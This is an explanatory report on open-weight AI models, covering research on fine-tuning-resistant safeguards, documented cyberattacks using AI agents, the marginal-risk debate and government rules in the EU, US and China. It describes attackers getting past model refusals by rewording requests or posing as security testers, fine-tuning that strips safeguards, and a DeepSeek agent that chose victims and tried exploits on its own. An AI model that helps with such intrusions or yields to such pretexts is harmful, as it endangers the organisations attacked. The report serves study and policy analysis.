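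In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues presented TAR, the best-known early method, and reported that its safeguards survived hundreds of steps of hostile retraining. According to O'Brien and colleagues, later tests by Qi and colleagues and by Che and colleagues found that TAR resisted retraining poorly and that the protected models wrote less fluently and lost unrelated abilities. O'Brien's team left TAR out of its own comparison because the method is expensive and hard to get working.

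Circuit breaking did best in Che and colleagues' comparison of defences, but in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments it quickly stopped working even when the team retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. A company could therefore accidentally destroy this safeguard by adapting the model to its own documents.

Jain and colleagues offered a likely explanation in 2023. They found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" over them, so a little more training can restore a hidden ability. This would also explain why filtering lasts longer, since a model that never learned the material has no hidden ability to restore.

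Researchers have proposed dozens of these defences without agreeing on how to test them, which has made them difficult to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. Shared tests make it harder to claim that a defence works after trying only a few weak attacks.

The defences may also have been aimed too narrowly, since a safeguard can pass every retraining test and still give little protection. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that known attacks involving no retraining raised the success rate against protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

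Some newer work tries to stop a published model from later learning a chosen skill. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* describes the goal as blocking that skill even when someone trains the model on material the developer never used, while keeping the model useful for everything else. If this worked, it would address a weakness of filtering, which is that a filtered model can still be taught what it missed. It is much harder than preserving refusals, because the developer cannot know what material an attacker will choose.

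*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight AI, urges developers to build safeguards into the models themselves but calls the available approaches "early-stage and technically demanding". For now, developers can most reliably control a large open-weight model by deciding whether and when to publish it. Z.ai did this when it delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights, but it no longer had that control once the files were online.

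## Recorded misuse and the argument over marginal risk

Attackers have used open-weight models in real operations, but the most damaging recorded cases from 2025 and 2026 involve closed ones. This is weak evidence of which kind is more dangerous, because a company can monitor how people use a model on its own servers, while nobody can monitor a private copy.

### Operations that used open-weight models

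Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has published the most detailed case. A Chinese-speaking hacker in Zhuhai connected DeepSeek to Hermes Agent, an open-source program that lets a model run commands on a computer, and gave it orders through the messaging app Telegram. In a session on 7 May 2026, the model looked for victims by itself:

1. It downloaded a public exploit for Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and found 84 installations online. One ran a vulnerable version, but its settings blocked the attack.
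2. It gave up on Langflow, compared ten families of software by how many installations were exposed, and chose n8n, a program for automating office work. China alone had 25,209 exposed copies.
3. It sampled about 100 of these, probed about 40 and found three with vulnerable versions. The exploit needed a form that anyone could use without logging in, and none of the three had one.

All of the model's own attacks failed. Working by hand, the hacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 thinks the model's attacks nearly succeeded, because only the victims' settings prevented a break-in. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks. The case shows what an open-weight model can do for an attacker, but this attacker did not need the weights. He used DeepSeek through the company's own API, so the company could have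 closed his account.

In August 2026 TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, said that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. According to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, one group wrote exploits with DeepSeek, and another used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. A third attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a model that was probably DeepSeek. TeamT5 attributes DeepSeek's popularity to its low cost and weak safeguards. But the reported doubling comes without a start date or a number of attacks, and the researchers could not always tell which model a group had used. OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, adds no evidence because it draws on the same research, though its machine-written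 summary attributes the whole increase to DeepSeek.

About a month after Kimi K3's weights became public, TeamT5 had not recorded any incident involving the model, which it thinks is too expensive for hackers to run.

Arctic Wolf, another security company, searched collections of malware, so its findings don't depend on what model providers disclose. Between February 2025 and February 2026 it found over 22,000 files that matched its patterns for AI-related code. Some contained traces of DeepSeek, while others called an AI service as they ran. This is good evidence that malware authors use AI widely, but a file rarely shows whether its author downloaded the model or used a hosted one. Sellers' claims don't help much either. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes a criminal toolkit that was advertised as a purpose-built AI but ran on public models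 such as Google's closed Gemini.

### Misuse of closed models

Anthropic disclosed the best-known case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. The hackers told Claude they worked for a security firm and were testing defences. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work without human help, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

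Ten months later Anthropic reported that criminals and lone individuals had adopted the same way of working. It also described a Russian espionage group whose AI agents tested its malware against security products and rewrote it until it was no longer detected. The group took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. In a separate case, criminals stole access credentials for over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

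Not all of these attackers were experts. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) retells a case from OALABS Research in which a young man in Addis Ababa used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He gave vague instructions and claimed to be running authorized tests. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request.

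Uren believes the same hacker could now do as well with Qwen 3.6 running on his own machine. That is plausible for ordinary break-ins, but nobody has repeated the attacks with Qwen.

### Why the record favours open models

The way each case came to light matters as much as its outcome.

| Operation | Main models | Outcome | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage, 2025 | Claude (closed) | about 30 targets, a few breached | Anthropic monitored its own service |
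| Russian espionage, 2026 | Claude (closed) | emails from at least eight organisations, identity records | Anthropic monitored its own service |
| Hacker in Addis Ababa | Claude, GPT-5.2 (closed) | at least 14 companies breached | researchers obtained his files |
| Hacker in Zhuhai | DeepSeek (open) | AI attacks failed, manual ones succeeded | the agent put his files online by mistake |
| Campaign against Japan's prime minister | ChatGPT refused, others unknown | apparently went ahead | an operator also used ChatGPT |

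The last case comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert online campaign against the prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The same user later had it edit status reports, which suggested the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. They described a wider operation with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and mostly Chinese AI models run on its own computers. OpenAI learned about those models only because someone pasted text about them into a service it could see. It can't tell whether one of them did the planning ChatGPT had refused to do.

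Providers, by contrast, can count the misuse they detect on their own services. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that 67.3% of them had used Claude to write malware, and warns that more skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid being monitored.

A short list of open-weight incidents is weak evidence that open weights are safe, because misuse of private copies may be detected less often than misuse of closed models. It is also not evidence that many attacks have gone undetected. Suppose 1,000 attackers use closed models and 1,000 use private copies of open ones. If providers catch 40% of the first group and investigators find 1% of the second, the public record will contain 400 closed cases and ten open ones, although the amount of misuse is the same. Nobody knows the real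 percentages. OpenAI's finding of little misuse of GPT-2 was weak evidence of safety for the same reason.

Recorded cases show more clearly what attackers gain from AI. OpenAI (2025) found that attackers mostly added AI to established methods to work faster and did not gain new kinds of attack. Anthropic's later cases suggest that greater speed alone can let attackers do a lot of damage.

### Marginal risk

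Even a complete count of incidents would not settle the argument, because some of the attackers would have succeeded without an open model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) therefore examines marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond what people can already do with closed models, older software and the internet. The paper applies its six-step method to the use of AI to find software flaws. The last column updates its answers.

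| Step | Their answer in early 2024 | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who would do what, and how? | hackers, small groups or states automate the search for flaws | agents can also choose victims and try exploits |
| 2. What is the risk without open models? | attackers already have automated tools, and one flaw is enough | closed models help attackers too |
| 3. What defences exist? | layers of security, updates, rewards for reporting flaws | the same, with less time to react |
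| 4. What do open models add? | no known case of successful malicious use | GLM-5.3 built working browser exploits; the Zhuhai agent's attacks failed |
| 5. How easily can defenders respond? | they can use the same models and know their own systems better | still true, if they have the staff |
| 6. What does the answer assume? | defenders keep better tools and use them | better tools exist, but many organisations don't use them |

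The automated tools in the second step include fuzzers, which feed a program huge amounts of odd input until it crashes. Fuzzers had found flaws for years before language models existed, which is a large part of why Kapoor and colleagues in 2024 judged the marginal risk to be low.

That judgement now holds up better for some threats than for others. They insist on analysing each threat separately, and most of the new evidence concerns attacks on known flaws. GLM-5.3's browser exploits now make "low" hard to defend for that threat. The evidence on discovering unknown flaws is thinner, and GLM-5.3 often succeeded at Irregular's version of that task by remembering the original code.

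Marginal risk also depends on what a model is compared with. K3.1 Pro adds a great deal for an attacker who has only a search engine and a fuzzer, but it may add nothing for one who already has DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored slightly higher on Moonshot's own security test. If each of five successive releases made attackers 10% more successful than the last, no single release would look alarming, but together they would make attackers 61% more successful. OpenAI's team gave a similar warning when it released gpt-oss.

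The marginal risk of open models over closed ones depends on how well the closed models' safeguards work. Those safeguards barely hindered the hacker in Addis Ababa, so an open model would have added little for him, but they apparently did hinder the hacker in Zhuhai. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it believed was his. Unit 42 thinks controls like these probably pushed him towards DeepSeek. This marginal risk therefore grows as closed providers get better at stopping abuse.

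The framework does not always favour openness, even though several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that publish open models, including Meta and EleutherAI. The paper found a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone can fine-tune an open image generator on a particular person and run it on a phone. It also found that six of the seven misuse studies it examined had skipped or only partly covered some of the framework's steps. It concluded that those studies could not show an increased risk on their own, but not that they were wrong.

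Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework cannot determine whether a model should be released. It does not weigh benefits against risks, and it covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of. It also gives no guidance on what to do while the evidence is incomplete, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

### The case for restriction

People who want limits on release argue that publishing a model too early is worse than publishing it too late, because a delayed model can still be released but a published one can never be taken back. They add that anyone can then remove its safeguards, that nobody can monitor its use, and that the next model will be more capable. On this view, it makes no sense to wait for proven harm, because by then the files will be on thousands of computers. According to Kapoor and colleagues, Seger and colleagues (2023), for example, expect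 public weights to help malicious users with disinformation, targeted phishing and attacks on critical infrastructure.

Anthropic says that the open-weight models it tested on simulated intelligence and weapons tasks performed worse than the best closed models but often still reached concerning levels. But Dario Amodei opposes a ban. In a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, he calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thinks it is pointless to forbid American businesses to use Chinese models, because law-abiding American businesses are not the people he worries about. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, which it could do in secret. He wants tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

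The tests could matter more for open models than Amodei's wording suggests. He relies on testing to show whether a model's risks can be reduced. If the tests covered what a model can do after hostile fine-tuning, a very capable open model might fail while an equally capable closed one passed, because the closed model's developer controls its fine-tuning. Unless someone finds safeguards that survive fine-tuning, a rule that treats open and closed models alike could keep the strongest open models off the market. Amodei points to research on training models in modules as one possible solution.

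Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that he uses fear to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. It also reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made much the same charge about the espionage disclosure of November 2025. The charge was strange in that case, because the disclosure showed a closed model's safeguards failing. Amodei answers that his tests would exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Anthropic would still gain from weaker competition, but that doesn't show whether its claims about risk are true.

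A harder objection is that one developer's restraint achieves little if another soon publishes an equally capable model. Amodei partly accepts this. He says testing would have to be global to work and would need China's agreement, which he thinks might be possible for biological weapons.

### The case for openness

The most prominent statement of the other side is an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's debut prompted the letter while the Trump administration was considering action against open models. The letter had 25 signatories when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it on 24 July (Fortune, 2026), and 235 by 2 August, according to a count in Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

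Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had presented both companies as opponents of open models. But OpenAI signed the letter, as did Google, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that had declined. Many signatories have an obvious interest in open models. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to people who run them, and Together AI and Fireworks host them. Palo Alto Networks also signed, although its own researchers documented the DeepSeek attacks.

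The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. They mainly argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers' to find flaws and rehearse attacks before criminals do. Amodei replies that broad access could just as easily help attackers more than defenders. Both can be right, depending on the field. In software, a company can use the same model to test its own code and repair the flaws it finds, with access to its systems that an outsider lacks. In biology, Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while defenders would need years.

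Defenders could also use closed models, which are stronger. But Uren points out that a provider cannot tell legitimate security work from crime without knowing the user's intentions. A filter strict enough to have stopped the hacker in Addis Ababa would probably also have blocked many real security testers, and those testers could turn to an open model.

Open weights clearly benefit outside research. Kapoor and colleagues note that closed developers retire old models, which makes experiments impossible to repeat, and that built-in safeguards interfere with some studies. Most of what researchers know about removing safeguards comes from experiments on open weights. Amodei does not accept that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, and so far the experiments have broken more safeguards than they have produced. Much outside research uses small models, so it supports publishing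 some models more than it supports publishing the most capable one. The exception is research on whether results from small models hold for large ones.

Nobody else can see what people do with a private copy of a model, which protects their privacy but also lets misuse go undetected. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring with the companies that host their models, but this would not cover private machines.

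The two sides are closer on competition than the dispute suggests. The signatories expect open models to lower prices and keep customers from depending on one supplier, and Amodei agrees for at least some uses. The signatories go further and treat a few closed models as a danger in themselves, since they can be breached or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. Kapoor and colleagues add that each closed developer decides alone what its model may output.

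The signatories also warn that early restrictions would drive innovation overseas. An American ban on publishing model weights would not bind Moonshot or DeepSeek, and would extend the lead Chinese developers have in open models. This is a good argument against a ban by one country, but a weaker one against an international agreement, or against one developer delaying release while defenders fix the vulnerabilities its model can find.

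### Does the lag give defenders time?

Since closed models usually gain an ability first, defenders could in principle use the months before an open model catches up. For cyber security, most estimates put that period at four to seven months. Several things have to go right for it to help:

1. The closed developer tells defenders what its model can do, or gives them access, soon after the model works.
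2. Its safeguards keep attackers from using the same model in the meantime.
3. Defenders find the flaws, write the fixes and get people to install them before an equally capable open model appears.
4. The open model does not arrive early.

Developers have begun to help with the first. In June 2026 OpenAI started Patch the Planet, a programme with the security firm Trail of Bits to improve open-source software. The misuse of Claude shows that the second often fails. Kimi K3's early success on UK AISI's simulated network showed that the fourth is uncertain too.

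Installing the fixes is the slowest part. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days after a fix was available to fix half of the serious flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. About 8% were still open after a year, because the last systems take longer. If organisations had kept fixing half of the remainder every 55 days, about 21% would have been open after four months and 7% after seven.

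Those figures make the defenders' position look better than it is, because someone must first find each flaw and write the fix. If that takes two of the four months, almost half of the flaws would still be unpatched when the open model is released. One of the three vulnerable n8n installations that the Zhuhai hacker's agent found was running version 1.18.0, more than a hundred releases behind the version with the fix, so its owner would not have been ready after four months or even a year.

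If an existing open model can turn a fix into an exploit, attackers can start work on the day the fix comes out, however far open models lag behind closed ones. Uren reports that the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned in June that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. A lag of several months helps defenders most with flaws that only closed models can find, in software that updates itself, such as browsers and phones. It helps least with old servers and industrial machines that nobody maintains.

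In biology, building defences would take much longer than open models take to catch up. Amodei says defending against an engineered virus would take several years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that developed Covid vaccines in under a year but then had to manufacture and distribute them. The longest lag that CAISI has measured for open models in general is eight months, which would cover only the start of that work.

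## What governments have decided about open weights

By early December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States nor China had banned developers from publishing model weights. The EU imposes obligations on the developers of the largest models. The United States mostly limits what its own agencies may use and how many chips Chinese companies may rent. China makes its companies register exports of AI technology and has proposed requiring a licence.

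| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it covers | Consequence for open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models | in force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | general-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10^25 FLOP | the stricter duties apply even under an open licence |
| California's SB 53 | in force since January 2026 | models above 10^26 FLOP | the developer must publish safety information |
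| New York's RAISE Act | takes effect in January 2027 | models above 10^26 FLOP | much the same |
| US testing before release | voluntary, text not public | closed American models | open models left out |
| US order on DeepSeek | in force since July 2026 | civilian agencies and their contractors | no DeepSeek products |
| US rule on rented chips | in force since November 2026 | large rentals to Chinese companies abroad | may slow the training of new models |
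| Open-Source AI Leadership Act (US) | bill | American and foreign open models | promotes the first, publicises risks of the second |
| China's export registration | in force since October 2026 | 23 listed AI technologies, among others | the developer registers before exporting |
| China's export licences | draft | core technology of the largest or best models | automatic licence for open releases |

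### The EU's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, such as large language models, since 2 August 2025. Under Article 53, a developer must keep technical documentation for the regulator, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training content.

The first two duties don't apply to a free and open-source model. A model qualifies if its developer publishes the weights and information about its architecture and use, and if its licence lets anyone use, change and share it. Much of what a regulator or customer would ask for is then already public. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required, because people can learn little about the training data from the weights.

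The European Commission, which enforces these rules, reads the exemption narrowly. Its guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that allow only research, that restrict companies above a certain number of users, or that require a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Llama's licence fails this test because of its limit of 700 million users. Kimi K3's very probably fails too, because Moonshot requires a separate agreement from large hosts. DeepSeek's recent models pass because they use the MIT licence, which has no such conditions.

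The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines by capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used. The Commission may also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, for instance because of its benchmark results or number of users.

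According to the Act's preamble, early notice is especially important for open models because compliance is harder to achieve after release. Two of the four duties also become much less useful by then. A developer cannot protect weights from theft after giving them away, and it rarely hears about incidents on other people's machines. The duties that matter for open weights are testing and risk reduction, and both have to happen before publication.

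### Three models and the 10^25 threshold

Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is clearly above the threshold. But Meta has until 2 August 2027 to comply, because the Act gives developers more time for models released before August 2025.

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold, so the presumption does not apply to it, even though it beat Llama on most tests. The threshold was set with dense models in mind and therefore covers only the weaker of the two models. Only a decision by the Commission could correct this.

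Kimi K3 very probably passed the threshold. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Epoch AI puts the largest Chinese models at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations. The Commission's guidelines also count post-training and the computing used to generate synthetic training data, which makes it even harder to argue that K3.1 Pro falls below the threshold. Both models came out after August 2025, so their developer gets no extra time to comply.

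### Enforcing the Act against a developer in Beijing

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers apply to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Under the guidelines, uploading a model to a public repository counts as putting it on the market. A foreign developer of a model with systemic risk must also appoint a representative in the EU, who answers to the Commission.

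The Commission would have difficulty collecting a fine from a company with no office, bank account or other property in Europe. It would need help from a court in the company's own country, and courts seldom enforce another government's administrative fines. Several European data-protection authorities have fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company without a European office, tens of millions of euros, and the company has largely ignored the fines.

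Authorities have more power over a company's European business. In January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company claimed that European law did not apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download R1's weights. Losing European customers would be a real cost for a company like Moonshot, which sells subscriptions and API access, but hardly any cost for a developer that only publishes files.

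A developer could try to avoid the Act by excluding Europe in its licence. The guidelines then treat any company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU as the model's provider, with the provider's duties. The Commission can enforce those duties against that company, but the company did not train the model and may know little about how it was made.

### Washington's policy from 2024 to 2026

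The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency that advises the president, carried out the first American review of open weights, which President Biden had ordered in October 2023. Its July 2024 report found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. The report advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with warning signs agreed in advance, and restrict access to weights or take other steps if the risks became serious enough. It also compared open models with closed models and other existing technology, as Kapoor and colleagues had in their work on marginal risk.

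President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 is friendlier to open models. It leaves developers to decide whether to publish their models, and it calls open models strategically valuable because they could become global standards. The plan is a statement of policy, so it doesn't permit or forbid anything by itself.

Kimi K3 prompted challenges to this policy a year later. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that some officials considered restricting open-weight models, and that the White House's science director, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's Blackwell chips. One possible penalty was placement on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply with controlled goods without a licence. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning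 Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, reports that by 15 October the government had not listed any of the developers over distillation or issued a general policy on it. Zhou describes the result as a mix of technical defences, limits on government purchases and support for American competitors.

Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would not have made K3 illegal, because the list restricts what Americans send to a company and leaves them free to download from it. A ban on possessing or sharing the weights would probably face a First Amendment challenge, since federal courts in the 1990s and 2000 treated encryption source code as protected speech. It is unclear whether that protection also covers weights, which people did not write and cannot read.

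### Testing that leaves out open models

In June 2026 Trump signed an order that created a voluntary programme for testing advanced models before release. Xinhua, China's state news agency, says it gives the government access up to 30 days in advance. On 4 August, officials explained the details to AI companies in a private meeting. People familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that Chinese open-weight models would not be tested. NDTV Profit's *China's Open-Weight Models Will Be Spared US Safety Tests* says the White House had no immediate comment, so the report of an exemption relies on unnamed sources rather than a published decision.

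Xinhua, citing American press reports, adds that the programme also exempts American open-weight models and covers only closed American models with the strongest cyber abilities. The government could include open models later if their abilities increased sharply.

Exempting Chinese developers changes little, because a voluntary American programme could not compel them to take part. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, also evaluates Chinese models without an invitation from their developers, as it did with K3. The exemption for American open models is harder to defend, because their developers cannot fix or withdraw downloaded copies if testers find a problem after release.

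### The order on DeepSeek

The Department of Homeland Security went further, but only within the government, by ordering civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. Its secretary signed the order on 24 July 2026, and the department made it public on 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. The legal basis is a 2018 law on security risks in government purchasing. Agencies had 60 days from the order to request exceptions, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), so the deadline passed almost a month before the order became public.

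The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Contractors who supply civilian agencies must look for such products in their government work and report any they find within three business days, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). It is unclear from the wording whether the order covers the many smaller models that were trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers but contain none of its weights.

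Most of the department's reasons concern DeepSeek's hosted service. According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), the department objected that the company stores data in China, can track its users, and could pass what officials type to the Chinese state. None of this happens when an agency runs downloaded weights on its own computers. The department also warned that the models themselves may contain malware or other weaknesses, but the research it cited found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. It thus treated the app and the weights as one product, though its evidence was mainly about the app.

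Global Security Mag's *DHS bans DeepSeek AI products across federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that the order does not affect private businesses or consumers. The order also does not cover other Chinese developers. In September, three federal agencies had accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models, but the order does not stop civilian agencies from using Kimi K3.1 Pro.

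### Bills in Congress and laws in the states

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would write encouragement of American open models into law. It advanced in Congress on 1 September 2026 but is still a bill. Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, a critical account in a Chinese state newspaper, describes two main provisions. The government would promote the use of qualifying open models at home and abroad and regularly publish the risks of models from "foreign adversaries". Neither provision would stop an American company from using a Chinese model.

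California already has a law, SB 53, on the most advanced models. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, describe their safety assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

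California's SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. It defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, so publishing the weights counts as deployment. But it doesn't forbid publication or require the developer to keep control of copies. Its rule on protecting weights from theft covers only unreleased weights. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes much the same approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

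Neither law seems to cover any of today's leading open-weight models. Moonshot would have had to pretrain K3 on about 160 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and Meta would have needed almost 400 trillion for the open version of Muse Spark. Mixtures of experts use so little compute per token that a model can lead the open rankings at a fifth of the threshold. Post-training adds to the total, but K3's would have to use several times as much compute as its pretraining to reach the threshold.

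Congress may replace these laws before they apply to an open model. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan drafted as part of a larger package, would require developers of the most capable systems to publish risk plans, report incidents and submit to outside reviewers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the package would move the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. In mid-September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined bill in December.

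### China's registration duty and draft licence

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. The public could comment until 15 November. The proposed additions were still in draft as of 20 November, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

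One part, which took effect immediately, requires companies to register with the commerce ministry before they export any of the 40 technologies. It covers selling a technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, or passing control of it to a foreign owner. The announcement doesn't list open releases, but ChinaTalk points out that the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases.

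The first reports suggest that registration is quick. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and foreign licensing by 22 October, six days after the announcement, according to a social media account of the state broadcaster cited in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The government has an interest in advertising quick registration, but Moonshot also published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, when the registration requirement was in force, so the requirement did not prevent the release of the strongest open model.

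The draft licence would cover a model's weights, source code, architecture and training methods if the model meets any one of three conditions:

1. Its training used at least 10^26 FLOP.
2. It has at least two trillion parameters.
3. It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as general performance, safety or usage.

The parameter threshold matters most for now. ChinaTalk finds that no released Chinese model had reached the compute threshold by 20 October, while Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 both exceed two trillion parameters. A developer could avoid the parameter threshold by building a slightly smaller model, but the third condition is broad enough to cover it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has only 552 billion parameters and was the most-used model on OpenRouter.

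The commerce ministry promises an automatic licence for open releases, which would let a company export as soon as it reports the release. Technology that is already public would need no licence, so copies of K3.1 Pro could still circulate. Both promises come from the draft and a ministry statement. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) warns companies not to treat them as law before the final text is published.

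An "automatic" licence may not be immediate. Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that China has no established procedure for automatic licences on technology, and that those for imported goods usually take ten working days. He expects the ministries to monitor releases more than obstruct them, but notes that they could later use the system to delay or block one. The draft would also let companies sell foreigners access through an API or an app without a licence. If the final rules still require a licence only for releasing weights, a developer in a hurry would have a small extra reason to keep its model closed.

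The automatic licence would apply only to restricted technologies. The draft bans the export of some others outright, including AI that generates malicious code well enough to attack critical infrastructure, military or core government systems. The published descriptions don't make clear whether the ban covers only tools built for attack or also general models with strong enough hacking skills. If it covers such a general model, the developer could not publish it at all.

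Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, connect the draft with recent releases. Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' offensive cyber abilities, and Alibaba presented its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing its weights. The draft cannot be the whole cause, because Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro only a week after the proposal and must have chosen the training data earlier. The ministries do say, however, that they had consulted leading companies in advance. Alibaba had kept its largest models, the Max class, closed until Qwen3.8 and may simply have returned to that practice.

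### Before release

Control is most effective while the developer still has the only copy of the model. The developer can test it, remove dangerous training data, delay publication or withhold the weights. Governments can require some of these steps. The EU does so, on paper, for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and China would gain a way to do so through licences. The United States has so far left these decisions to developers.

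Governments have the most power over companies based in their own territory, so while the leading open models are Chinese, China's decisions matter more than those of the EU or the United States. China's own security may give it a reason to control dangerous models, since a model that can break into foreign networks can also break into Chinese ones. The commerce ministry named attacks by non-state groups as a reason for its proposal.

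### At hosting services

After a model's weights are released, governments can still regulate the hosts that most users of the largest models depend on. A law could require hosts to keep logs, refuse certain requests or check who their customers are. No major government has written such rules specifically for open-weight models, though general laws on crime and data protection apply to hosts.

The DeepSeek order is an example of a government acting as a customer. If enough large buyers refuse a model, hosts and software companies have less reason to offer it. Such refusals reduce ordinary use much more than misuse, because people who intend misuse aren't bound by those buyers' procurement rules.

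Rules for hosts would not cover anyone with enough hardware to run a model themselves, and a home computer is enough for small models. A customer turned away by an American host could also look for one in another country. Hosting rules would therefore work best against people who need the largest models and have little money or expertise.

### Through chips

American export law generally does not cover information that anyone can already obtain, so it places few limits on published weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints, of which chips are the most obvious.

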